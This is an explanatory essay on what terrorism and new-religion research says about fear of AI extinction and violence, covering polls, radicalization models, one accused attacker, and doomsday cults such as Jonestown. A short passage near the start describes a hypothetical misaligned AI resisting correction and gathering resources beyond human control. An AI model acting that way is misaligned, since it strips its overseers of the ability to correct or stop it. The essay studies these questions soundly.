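# What radicalization research on apocalyptic belief says about AI doom and violence

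## What is being compared when AI doom is called an apocalyptic belief?

An apocalyptic belief, whether religious or secular, holds that the present world will soon end in catastrophe. Most people who hold such a belief live much as their neighbours do, but a few have killed for it, and scholars of terrorism, religion and psychology have studied for decades what separates those few from the rest. Since 2025, writers on extremism have applied that research to the newer fear that advanced artificial intelligence may kill everyone. More of them did so after the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. How far the research applies depends partly on how closely that fear resembles the older beliefs.

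### Millennialism, extremism and terrorism

Scholars of religion usually study such beliefs as forms of millennialism, a word that goes back to the thousand-year kingdom in the Book of Revelation. Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval and Reformation sects, gave the classic definition: believers expect a collective salvation that will come to this earth soon and suddenly, be brought about by supernatural agents, and make life perfect rather than merely better. The religion scholar Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, defines millennialism more loosely as "belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation". That salvation may be earthly or heavenly, and a divine or superhuman agent achieves it, alone or with human help. Millenarian groups expect this transition, often after a catastrophe.

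Wessinger then sorts believers by how they think the salvation will arrive. Catastrophic millennialists think humanity is in constant decline and expect a superhuman power to destroy the world and make a new one for the chosen. Progressive millennialists think people can build the new world themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. Contributors to a volume Wessinger edited classed Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which some thirty million people starved, as progressive millennialism, which led her to drop her initial assumption that it was gentler than the catastrophic kind. Other believers think they can stop the catastrophe by saying the rosary, by chanting or, occasionally, by violence. Wessinger calls this avertive apocalypticism, and it is the category closest to the fear of AI.

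Three more terms come from the study of political violence, and scholars still disagree about exactly how to define them. Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept or commit illegal or violent acts for a cause. Extremism usually means a commitment far outside a society's mainstream; stricter definitions add the conviction that one's own side can be safe or succeed only by harming another. Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, meant to frighten or coerce people beyond its immediate victims for a political, religious or ideological end. Researchers also distinguish radical opinion (believing that illegal or violent acts are justified) from radical action (committing them), because far more people hold the opinion than act on it.

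### What people who fear AI catastrophe believe

AI doom is the belief that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The usual argument starts from AI companies' stated aim of building systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train such systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a trained system pursues the goals its makers intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem. A system with different goals would have reason to resist correction and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it were also far more capable than people, they might not be able to stop it.

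People who make this argument often give a probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than ten per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Someone who gives a figure of ten per cent thinks that extinction will probably not happen but that the chance is still far too high to accept, so "doom" is an odd word for that view.

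People inside the AI field also share the worry. In 2023, hundreds of researchers, investors and academics, along with the heads of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### How many Americans share the fear

The share of people who say they expect AI to destroy humanity depends heavily on the wording of the question. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 and asked how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", a total of 53% after rounding. The published table has no "not sure" column, so people with no settled view appear to have had to pick a side. Other answers in the same table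 suggest that many respondents had no settled view. 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least about 24% must have rated both as likely.

Later polls used other wordings:

| Poll | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% think it likely that AI will destroy humanity |
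| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think extinction from AI likely |
| POLITICO/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

The POLITICO total is the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). According to SmarterArticles, 17% of those polled called the outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The highest figure in the table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about concern. People can be very concerned because they think extinction is probable, or because it would be terrible even if improbable, and the poll result doesn't distinguish between the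 two. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the scenario at the centre of AI doom.

Opinion has also begun to divide by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

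Many voters tell pollsters they fear extinction from AI, but few organize their politics around that fear. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and that nearly all of them, 25% of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two political issues. The most useful figure for the study of violence is the remaining 2% or so, about sixty people out of three thousand, who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their chief concerns. Street protest is rarer still. SmarterArticles notes that a London march in February 2026, which its organizers described as the largest ever held specifically on AI safety, drew around three hundred people.

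### What belief in the end of the world predicts

Psychologists had mostly measured apocalyptic belief by asking a single question, whether the end is near. Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan suspected that this grouped together people who would behave very differently. Their paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, *End of world beliefs are common*, reports six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a main survey of 1,409 US adults, for which they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

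*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes the questionnaire that came out of the pilots. It covers five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how close it feels, whether humans will cause it, whether a god or other supernatural force will cause it, how much control the respondent feels over it, and whether it will turn out to be good or bad. After answering, each participant read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological kind included unregulated AI. Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how much of its damage they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

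Nearly a third of the US sample expected the world to end in their lifetime, as UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* also reports. People who felt the end was close saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected a god to cause it gave less support to extreme action. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more damage but also gave more support to extreme action, which the researchers said puzzled them. Billet suggested to DW that this group tolerates more because people who believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow can bear threats that distress others.

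These links held up when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But they are correlations from a survey, so they cannot show that the belief causes the response.

The survey's examples of "extreme action" were spending a massive share of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law, both of which are government actions. The survey didn't ask participants whether they would break a law or hurt someone themselves, so it provides no direct evidence of their willingness to take radical action.

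The survey does offer a way to compare AI doom with other beliefs about the end of the world. A typical person who fears AI catastrophe would score high on the closeness of the end and on human causes, score very low on divine causes, and expect a bad outcome. In the survey, that profile was associated with taking the danger seriously and wanting drastic public measures, which roughly matches the demand to halt frontier AI development. Nonreligious participants came closest to this profile in other respects, but they felt the end was less imminent than the religious groups did.

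### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

The argument that belief in AI doom resembles apocalyptic belief rests on three features. The stakes are total, because everyone would die and nothing could compensate for that. The event is expected soon, within a decade or two on many forecasts. And the people who act on the belief are a small minority who think they see a danger most people ignore. The 2% in Jain's poll fits this last description better than the 53% in YouGov's.

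People who fear AI catastrophe, however, argue from premises about engineering and incentives that anyone can dispute, not from a prophet's revelation. Hubinger gave the lack of a plan for alignment as a reason for his estimate, so a working plan ought to lower it. By contrast, Wessinger describes how Annie Besant, the British social reformer who led the Theosophical Society, proclaimed a young man, Jiddu Krishnamurti, as the vehicle of a coming World Teacher. In 1929 Krishnamurti dissolved the order that awaited this Teacher, in Besant's presence, but she kept believing in his mission until she died four years later. Still, stating a belief as a probability does not guarantee that its holder will revise it, since a person can repeat "ninety per cent" for years without reconsidering it. Whether people who fear AI catastrophe do change their estimates when the evidence changes has to be checked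 case by case.

A larger difference, at least on paper, is that AI doom in its plain form includes no salvation. No chosen group survives, and no better world replaces this one. Wessinger's definition of millennialism requires salvation, and the extremism researcher Peden, in *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism*, likewise describes apocalypticism as a vision of cataclysm followed by redemption or rebirth. The difference is smaller for people who also think that AI, if it goes well, will end disease and poverty. They expect either ruin or something close to paradise, and hope to influence which one happens. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik coined the term "avertive millennialism" for the belief that the faithful can prevent the disaster and then enjoy a collective salvation, and some hopes for AI come close to it.

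Leadership differs too. Wessinger holds that the path of a millennial movement depends partly on its leader's character. The people who fear AI catastrophe have prominent writers and several rival organizations, but no single leader who decides what the rest believe or do. This may not be true of a small group that splits from the wider movement.

### The dispute over the label

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that apocalyptic talk about AI makes violence more likely. Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, reasons that a person who believes the end is near will tolerate more risk, and so will be readier to support or commit extreme acts. To such a person, ordinary ethical rules also seem to no longer apply. The Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality and create urgency,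 and white supremacist accelerationists attack people and infrastructure to bring down the present system faster. Abrams sees the same logic in the Altman attack and in the Zizians, a small group with roots in the online rationalist community that Abrams connects to six deaths. Abrams puts much of the blame on AI executives, whose own warnings supply the apocalyptic language.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Abrams starts from people who turned violent and finds apocalyptic belief in their past, but does not examine how many others held the same belief without becoming violent. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and such a common belief cannot by itself explain rare acts of violence. The survey by Billet and colleagues supports only part of the mechanism. It links believing the end is near to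 supporting drastic government measures, which is different from being willing to commit violence. The respondents who tolerated more risk were those who welcomed the end, and people who fear AI catastrophe do not welcome it.

Abrams's remedy, that AI leaders be open about risks and avoid "doomerism", is also hard to apply. Abrams quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need for a sober, fact-based discussion. Yet the article's examples of apocalyptic narrative include an Anthropic post calling for slower development so that humans do not lose control of AI. If that post is both sober and apocalyptic, tone does not distinguish a warning from a provocation, and Abrams gives no other test.

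People who fear AI catastrophe have a different complaint, that the word "apocalyptic" discredits a reasoned warning without answering it, because listeners think of failed prophets and stop examining the argument. For example, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls the executives' warnings "millenarian narratives" with theological overtones, and sets aside what they really believe to argue that such talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. That may be a fair criticism of the executives' motives, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Warnings of nuclear war had the same total stakes and urgency, and they were about missiles that existed.

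The two positions answer different questions, so both can be right. Whether or not a warning is true, it may push an unstable listener towards violence or leave everyone who hears it peaceful. Billet and colleagues likewise write that apocalyptic narratives have consequences "irrespective of their accuracy". The two sides do conflict over what to do. If the danger is real, softening the warnings to prevent a few attacks could do far more harm than it prevents. If the danger is not real, the warnings create a risk of violence without protecting anyone.

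Neither side thinks that belief alone makes a person violent. Researchers and commentators most often name four other factors that may matter. Isolation removes the friends and relatives who might argue back. Certainty makes a risk that people might reduce look inevitable, which seems to excuse any action. A perceived lack of options makes lawful action look pointless, whether or not it is, and grievance gives the person someone to blame.

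## How many people who expect a catastrophe ever become violent?

Very few people who expect a catastrophe become violent. Nearly a third of the US adults surveyed by Billet and colleagues expected the world to end in their lifetime. Nationwide, that would be roughly 80 million people, and every count of American political violence, for any cause, is far smaller. Researchers have therefore asked how often people act on extreme beliefs and what sets apart those who do. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko built a widely used model of this gap between belief and action.

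### Two pyramids

After the attacks of September 2001, security officials began to use "radicalization" for whatever happens to a person before they carry out a terrorist attack. Many researchers pictured a single process in which someone's views harden until they act. In 2008, McCauley and Moskalenko drew this process as one pyramid, with sympathizers near the bottom and terrorists at the top. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes the two pyramids that replaced it, one for opinions and one for actions.

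The opinion pyramid has four levels. People at the base don't care about the cause. Sympathizers, one level up, believe in the cause but don't think it justifies violence. Justifiers, on the third level, think it does. People at the top feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence, which is a much stronger position than the justifiers', since a person can approve of an attack without feeling a duty to carry one out.

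The action pyramid also has four levels. The inert do nothing for the cause, activists work for it legally, radicals break the law for it, and terrorists attack civilians for it. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and a person's place on one poorly predicts their place on the other.

Even within the opinion pyramid, one level can change while another barely does. In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) reports three internet polls of US Muslims from 2016. The share who saw the war on terrorism as a war against Islam, the measure of sympathy, fell from 47% in January to 30% in June and was 32% in October. The share who thought violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam barely changed, at 10%, 8% and 9%.

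Polls can't measure behaviour, so for the action pyramid the two psychologists ask about intentions. Some questions concern demanding but legal acts, such as joining an organization that fights for the group's rights. Others concern illegal or violent acts, such as attacking police officers who are beating members of the group. Answers to the two kinds of question formed separate dimensions, which is some evidence that radicals are not just more committed activists.

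### Why the levels are not stages

Earlier accounts treated radicalization as a series of steps. In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam described it as a narrowing staircase on which nobody can skip a floor. A person perceives injustice on the ground floor, and on the floors above looks for options, grows angry at those who seem responsible, accepts a morality that justifies terrorism, joins a terrorist group, and finally comes to see enemy civilians as less than human. Two New York Police Department analysts, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, proposed four stages in 2007 after studying eleven jihadist plots. Their account barely explains the most important step, from believing that someone must act to planning an attack. Critics call the crudest version of this idea the conveyor belt, in which radical ideology carries a person mechanically to violence.

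McCauley and Moskalenko reply that people skip levels in both directions. They estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Many others act before they have the ideas, joining to avenge a personal wrong, follow a friend or lover, gain status, or escape a life that has gone wrong. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman traced 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that family and friendship ties were central to how they got involved. Some took up the ideology only after joining.

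Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, praised jihad and suicide bombing online for months but did nothing else. Then Jordanian intelligence officers forced him to go to Pakistan to make contact with the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. The militants he met there offered him the means to attack, and he killed several CIA officers at a base in Khost, Afghanistan. He wrote that he would have been ashamed to refuse. His opinions had hardly changed, but he now had an opportunity to act on them. The case doesn't show that opinion was irrelevant, though, since a doctor with no sympathy for jihad would presumably have turned the offer down.

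McCauley and Moskalenko admit that lone attackers fit the model less well. A lone attacker has no group to supply friendship, pressure or status, so the attacker's opinions may seem to lead directly to violence. The two psychologists think this is most plausible for people who are otherwise ordinary and well connected but feel unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. This exception matters for AI doom because the supposed victims are everyone alive.

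### The numbers, recomputed

The argument in *QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) rests on two comparisons. In the first, about 3% of US Muslims agreed in repeated polls that jihad was a personal moral obligation. The article projects this to 75,000 people, but 3% of the 2.15 million adult Muslims it cites is 64,500. Fewer than 100 US Muslims had links to terrorism between 2016 and 2018, which is fewer than one for every 645 people who held that opinion.

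The 3% figure is uncertain. The poll the article cites for it had 211 respondents, so 3% is about six people. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, or roughly 20,000 to 130,000 people. The people who answer internet polls may also be unrepresentative.

Their second comparison concerns QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a cabal of Satan-worshipping child abusers controls governments and the media. In a December 2020 poll, 17% of US adults endorsed a version of that claim. The article gives this as 36 million people, but 17% of the roughly 258 million adults counted in that year's census is about 44 million. By 24 February 2021, researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, had identified 56 QAnon followers who had committed ideologically motivated crimes, including those who entered the Capitol on 6 January. That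 is about one for every 780,000 adults who endorsed the claim. START's count later rose to about a hundred, or about one in 440,000.

The corrections don't change the main point that, in both cases, nearly everyone who held the opinion did nothing violent. On these figures the first rate could be nearly 700 times the second, but this doesn't show that QAnon followers are hundreds of times more peaceful, because the two polls asked about different levels of the opinion pyramid. Muslims answered a question about a duty to fight, while the QAnon respondents said whether they thought a claim was true. Someone can believe that a cabal runs the world without thinking that anyone should attack it. By McCauley and Moskalenko's own definitions, most of those 44 million people were sympathizers at most. The offender counts are also imperfect, because some of the people with links to terrorism may never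 have thought jihad was their duty.

Neither population consists of people who expect a catastrophe, so the comparisons are only a rough guide to those who do. Shortly before 2000, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service estimated that about 1,200 cults were active worldwide and that roughly 400 of them held doomsday beliefs. Any such total depends on how "cult" is defined, and many small groups never attract notice. But even if ten of those 400 groups had killed people, a far higher rate than for either set of individuals, they would make up only 2.5% of the doomsday groups.

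### Comparing violent and nonviolent radicals

Most studies of terrorists have the same weakness as Abrams's argument, because they start with people who turned violent and look for what those people had in common. A better design compares people who hold similar views but acted differently, though such studies are rare.

McCauley and Moskalenko summarize a 2010 study in which Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 "homegrown" terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups came from Britain, Canada, Denmark, France and the Netherlands. To count as a radical, a person had to want a caliphate, want sharia law, or support Muslims fighting Western forces in Iraq.

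The radicals and the terrorists had both felt some exclusion from society, distrusted the government, hated Western foreign policy and were somewhat cut off from their local communities. Many people in both groups had gone through some kind of identity crisis. But the radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, gone to university and held a job. The terrorists loathed Western society and culture, and had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam. Bartlett and colleagues also found that the terrorists had often moved in circles where friends urged each other on and violence earned status.

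If this is right, grievance and alienation distinguish people who might sympathize with a violent cause, while status and the company people keep have more to do with who joins in. The difference in religious understanding needs caution, though, because the researchers interviewed 20 of the 28 radicals at length but built the terrorists' profiles from court records and news reports. Someone who has hours to explain their religion will probably seem to understand it more deeply than someone whose views are known only from a trial transcript.

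Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues drew on a much larger body of evidence in a 2021 systematic review, pooling 127 studies of more than a hundred possible risk and protective factors. They analysed radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately. Background traits such as age and education, which researchers study most often, explained little. Psychological traits and factors that also predict ordinary crime had larger effects, though fewer studies had tested them. Much more of the evidence concerned attitudes than behaviour, because it is easier to survey a thousand students than to find enough offenders to compare. A factor that predicts who will agree with an extreme statement may therefore poorly predict who will attack someone, and researchers don't have the data to check this for many factors.

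### Do the polls exaggerate the gap?

It is easy to tick a box saying that violence is justified, and small changes in a question produce very different totals. In *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S*, Maese and Ritter report for Gallup that 16% of Americans think it is "sometimes OK" to use violence to achieve a political goal. In *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, a survey of 8,248 people, 35.6% said that violence was "usually or always" justified for at least one of 20 political aims. The second survey's wording sounds stricter, but respondents were counted if they gave that answer for any of the 20 aims.

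That 35.6% was a small rise from 32.3% a year earlier, and high-level personal willingness to commit violence didn't change over the same year. Groups can also differ in their support for violence without differing in their willingness to commit it. PsyPost's *MAGA Republicans are more likely to justify political violence, study finds* reports that supporters of that movement were more likely than others to call political violence justified but were generally no more willing to take part in it. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a preprint that found that support for political violence in the United States had fallen by mid-2026.

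This supports the distinction between opinion and action, but it makes the figure of one in 645 less reliable. If many of the 64,500 Muslims in the first comparison didn't mean what they told the pollster, then fewer people sincerely felt a duty to fight, and a larger share of them acted.

### Does opinion still raise the odds?

The low rates also don't show whether radical opinion makes violence more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 US Muslims linked to terrorism had believed that jihad was a personal duty. Then about one in 800 of the people with that belief would have had links to terrorism, against about one in 100,000 of the Muslims without it. Those with the belief would be about 130 times as likely to have such links, yet more than 99.8% of them would have none. To calculate the real ratio, researchers would need to know how many of the offenders held the belief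 beforehand, which neither paper reports.

McCauley and Moskalenko draw a parallel with suicide. In one study, about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts, and about 5% had ever attempted suicide. Suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of an attempt, but they are still relevant because people who attempt suicide have usually thought about it first.

People who justify violence but would never commit it may still contribute to it indirectly. The MAGA study suggested that widespread approval could create an environment in which violence by others becomes more likely. McCauley and Moskalenko have moved some way towards this view. Their *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026) calls for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, because that belief can encourage or discourage political violence.

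### The rival model

In 2019 the terrorism researchers James Khalil, John Horgan and Martine Zeuthen published the Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) model. Like the two pyramids, it separates opinion from action, but it plots both on one graph, with sympathy for ideologically justified violence on one axis and involvement in it on the other. A point shows where a person stands on both, and a line shows how they move over time. The researchers identify three kinds of driver. Structural motivators, such as repression, poverty and discrimination, mainly shape attitudes. Individual incentives, such as pay, status, belonging and revenge, shape behaviour. Enabling factors, such as contact with militants, affect both.

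McCauley grants that the graph is neater, but complains that its makers attacked the single pyramid he had abandoned and ignored the two-pyramid model that had replaced it. His main practical objection is about measurement. The two pyramids come with survey questions for each level, but the ABC model has none for its axes. He also knows of no repeated measurements of individuals that would let anyone draw the graph's lines.

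McCauley's strongest objection to Khalil and colleagues concerns lone attackers. They often leave manifestos that name a political grievance as the motive, and they act without help from a group or any obvious personal reward. In the ABC model, grievance affects behaviour only indirectly, by making people more open to incentives and enabling factors, and these attackers seem to have had neither. The objection is a good one, but it also raises a problem for McCauley's own model. If a grievance can move a lone person directly to violence, then opinion and action are more closely linked for lone attackers than his model suggests.

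Both models lead to similar advice about concentrating on what people do. McCauley describes parole officers in Britain who stopped arguing with people convicted of terrorism offences about whether Western governments harm Muslims. The officers conceded the grievance and asked whether violence did anything to relieve it. One could have the same conversation with someone who fears AI catastrophe without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

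### How many attackers feared extinction from AI?

To make the same calculation for AI doom, it helps to decide whom to count before looking at cases. A person counts here if they had said they feared AI would cause human extinction, and if police, prosecutors or other named accusers have publicly accused them of a violent act against people or property connected with AI.

Up to early December 2026, one person clearly meets that rule, the Texas man accused of the April attack on Sam Altman's home. He had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. A looser rule might add a founder of the protest group Stop AI, whom the group accused in November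 2025 of assaulting a fellow member and renouncing nonviolence, but the group said the assault was over access to its money. The deaths that Abrams connects to the Zizians don't count either, because the victims did not build AI.

Other incidents belong in different categories. Four days before the Altman attack, someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings. People in these disputes are usually angry about what is being built near their homes, and they can be just as angry if they think AI will never matter much. Ellis and colleagues also report that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened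 employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft.

The hardest case to classify is a break-in from September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, links the damage to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but the slogan the protesters left called on people to burn data centres. That slogan would suit someone who had lost a job or whose electricity bill had gone up as well as it would suit someone who feared extinction. The count excludes this case because the protesters' motive wasn't stated clearly enough.

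The rate then depends almost entirely on who counts as a believer. These figures apply the polls described earlier to about 265 million US adults and 174 million registered voters:

| Who counts as a believer | Approximate number | Rate for one accused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who think it likely that AI will destroy humanity (53%) | 140 million | 1 in 140 million |
| Voters who think extinction from AI likely (27%) | 47 million | 1 in 47 million |
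| Voters who think so and rank AI among their top two issues (about 2%) | 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |

If only 10,000 people are committed enough to organize their lives around the danger, the same single case gives a rate of one in 10,000. All the polls in the table also have the same weakness as the QAnon comparison. They asked whether extinction was likely, not whether violence to prevent it would be justified, so they don't show how many people are at the top of the opinion pyramid for AI. The nearest evidence is a study, quoted in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. But fear of technology is much broader than fear of extinction, and the study measured support for violence, not violent acts.

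A count of one shows that the number isn't zero and that fear of extinction from AI almost never leads to an attack, but it can't establish a trend. If such attacks happened at random at a steady average rate, a single attack would be compatible with an expected number for the period anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. A second attack next month would double the count and still fit within that range. One case also can't show whether people who fear extinction are more dangerous than people who don't, because that would take a comparable count of attackers among everyone else. The number of attackers also doesn't measure harm, because one person can kill many.

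The count is relevant to what the police should watch. Moskalenko and McCauley warn that policing opinion exaggerates a threat a hundredfold, wastes resources, and can create grievances that draw in people who would have stayed neutral. Some forces already police opinion. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centres, which they reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. If officers used fear of extinction as their warning sign instead, they would flag about 47 million voters, nearly all of them false positives.

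## Which apocalyptic groups turned violent, and what set them apart?

Scholars of new religions have asked what the few apocalyptic groups that killed had in common besides their belief. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) compares seven groups that expected the world to be destroyed, five of which ended in deaths. The book develops a theory that Wessinger presented to the FBI during a 1996 siege in Montana.

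### Ultimate concern and the three types

Wessinger uses the term "ultimate concern", which goes back to the theologian Paul Tillich, for a goal that is "more important than anything else in the universe" to the people who hold it. She thinks most people would change their ultimate concern if it put their lives in danger. Members of the violent groups kept theirs and were willing to kill or die for it. The goal doesn't have to involve a god, so the idea can also apply to secular causes.

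Wessinger's central hypothesis is that catastrophic millennialists, who expect the world to be destroyed before salvation comes, are likely to turn violent when they believe both that outsiders are persecuting them and that they are failing to achieve their ultimate concern. Persecution alone can strengthen a group, since many prophecies predict that the wicked will attack the faithful. A group that is failing but doesn't feel persecuted may just reinterpret its prophecy. When members believe they face both, Wessinger argues, they take desperate action to preserve their goal. The danger grows if they also give up on converting outsiders and try to save only themselves.

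She sorts the groups into three types by who starts the violence and why:

- Fragile groups start it themselves, because internal weaknesses and outside opposition together threaten their goal.
- Assaulted groups come under attack from outsiders who think them dangerous. Her examples include the Lakota band massacred at Wounded Knee in 1890 and the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, in 1993.
- Revolutionary groups believe they must overthrow an evil government to bring about salvation. The Montana Freemen, an armed antigovernment group, held out against the FBI for 81 days in 1996 before giving themselves up without any deaths.

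Wessinger later wrote that revolutionary movements have the potential for the most violence. She counts the Khmer Rouge among them. About two million Cambodians died of starvation, overwork and execution under its government.

### Jonestown, the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate

Wessinger classifies all three groups as fragile. Jim Jones, a preacher from Indiana, founded Peoples Temple, a racially mixed church that preached a form of communism and ran homes for elderly people and foster children. Jones expected a race war and a nuclear war, after which the survivors would build a communist society. In 1977 more than a thousand members moved to Jonestown, their settlement in the jungle of Guyana. By late 1978 Jones was addicted to drugs, the settlement was struggling to support itself, members were defecting, and relatives and reporters were campaigning against Jonestown.

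On 18 November 1978 a group of Jonestown men shot dead Congressman Leo Ryan, three journalists and a defector as they left after a visit. Then 909 people, including 294 children, died at the settlement, most of them apparently from poison. A follower in Guyana's capital killed her three children and herself, bringing the day's total to 918. Wessinger thinks the residents were trying to save their community. In her view, they saw no acceptable life in capitalist America, and by dying together they could prevent defectors and enemies from breaking up the group. Not all the residents' deaths were suicides, though, because the children couldn't consent and some of the adults had been confined or drugged.

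The Order of the Solar Temple was a secret society of mostly well-off French speakers in Switzerland, France, Quebec and Martinique. Its leader, Joseph Di Mambro, and its main recruiter, the homeopathic doctor Luc Jouret, taught that a cataclysm would precede a new Age of Aquarius, and that members would help bring about the new age by raising their consciousness. In the early 1990s, Di Mambro's son and the engineer who built the society's stage effects told members that the appearances of spiritual Masters at its ceremonies were faked. Members left and demanded their money back. Police began to investigate after an illegal gun purchase, and Di Mambro became seriously ill.

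The leaders decided that humanity was refusing to evolve, and began promising salvation on the star Sirius instead of on Earth. In October 1994, 52 people died in Switzerland and Quebec. A Swiss magistrate concluded that 15 had killed themselves, 30 had been lured into a ritual and shot, and seven had been executed as traitors. The dead included a three-month-old baby whom Di Mambro had declared the Antichrist. Another 16 people died in France in December 1995 and five in Quebec in March 1997.

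Heaven's Gate was a monastic group led by Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles. Members expected a spacecraft to carry them to "The Level Above Human", where they would live forever in perfected bodies. Nettles died in 1985 without being transformed. Wessinger (1998), in a draft of *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, writes that Applewhite later had severe heart disease and probably doubted that the group would stay together and keep its faith without him. In March 1997 Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves near San Diego, believing they were leaving their bodies to join Nettles on a spacecraft behind the Hale-Bopp comet. Two more members killed themselves later. The group harmed no outsiders and involved no children, and it had given money to doubters who wanted to leave.

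By these counts the three groups' violence killed 1,032 people, and only Ryan and the three journalists were outsiders. The rest were members, former members or their children. This "inward" violence was often murder. By the magistrate's count, 37 of the 52 people who died in the Solar Temple's first round of deaths had not killed themselves. The major exception to the inward pattern among the fragile groups is Aum Shinrikyo, which killed some of its own members and critics before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

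### The Canadian checklist

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) dates from December 1999, when security agencies worried about what such groups might do at the turn of the millennium. Its checklist covers a group's beliefs, its leadership and the actions of the authorities.

The agency lists five dangerous beliefs: that the world is divided between good and evil, that members are a persecuted elite, that the last days have begun, that members are certain to win a final battle they may have to trigger, and that salvation requires them to destroy their enemies. Under leadership, it lists control over members' daily lives, a leader whom no outside rules restrain, and withdrawal from society combined with preparations to fight. The authorities can make things worse by misunderstanding their role in the group's prophecy, negotiating without knowing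 its beliefs, acting hastily, or imposing penalties that confirm the group's fears.

The agency then gives five warning signs that a group is moving from belief to action:

- more illegal activity, especially buying weapons
- humiliation, such as a failed prophecy or a leader's arrest on minor charges
- a move to a rural area
- increasingly violent rhetoric
- a struggle over the leadership, which can include doubts about the leader's health

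The agency checked the Solar Temple against the list and found that most items matched, including weapons, near-bankruptcy, bad publicity, a recent change in leadership and a sick leader. But the analysts already knew that the group had turned violent, and they didn't report how many peaceful groups would also match. They also used the term "doomsday religious movement" only for groups that espoused violence. Because the list describes groups that the analysts had already picked out as dangerous, it is much less useful for telling dangerous groups from harmless ones.

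### Scoring violent and peaceful groups

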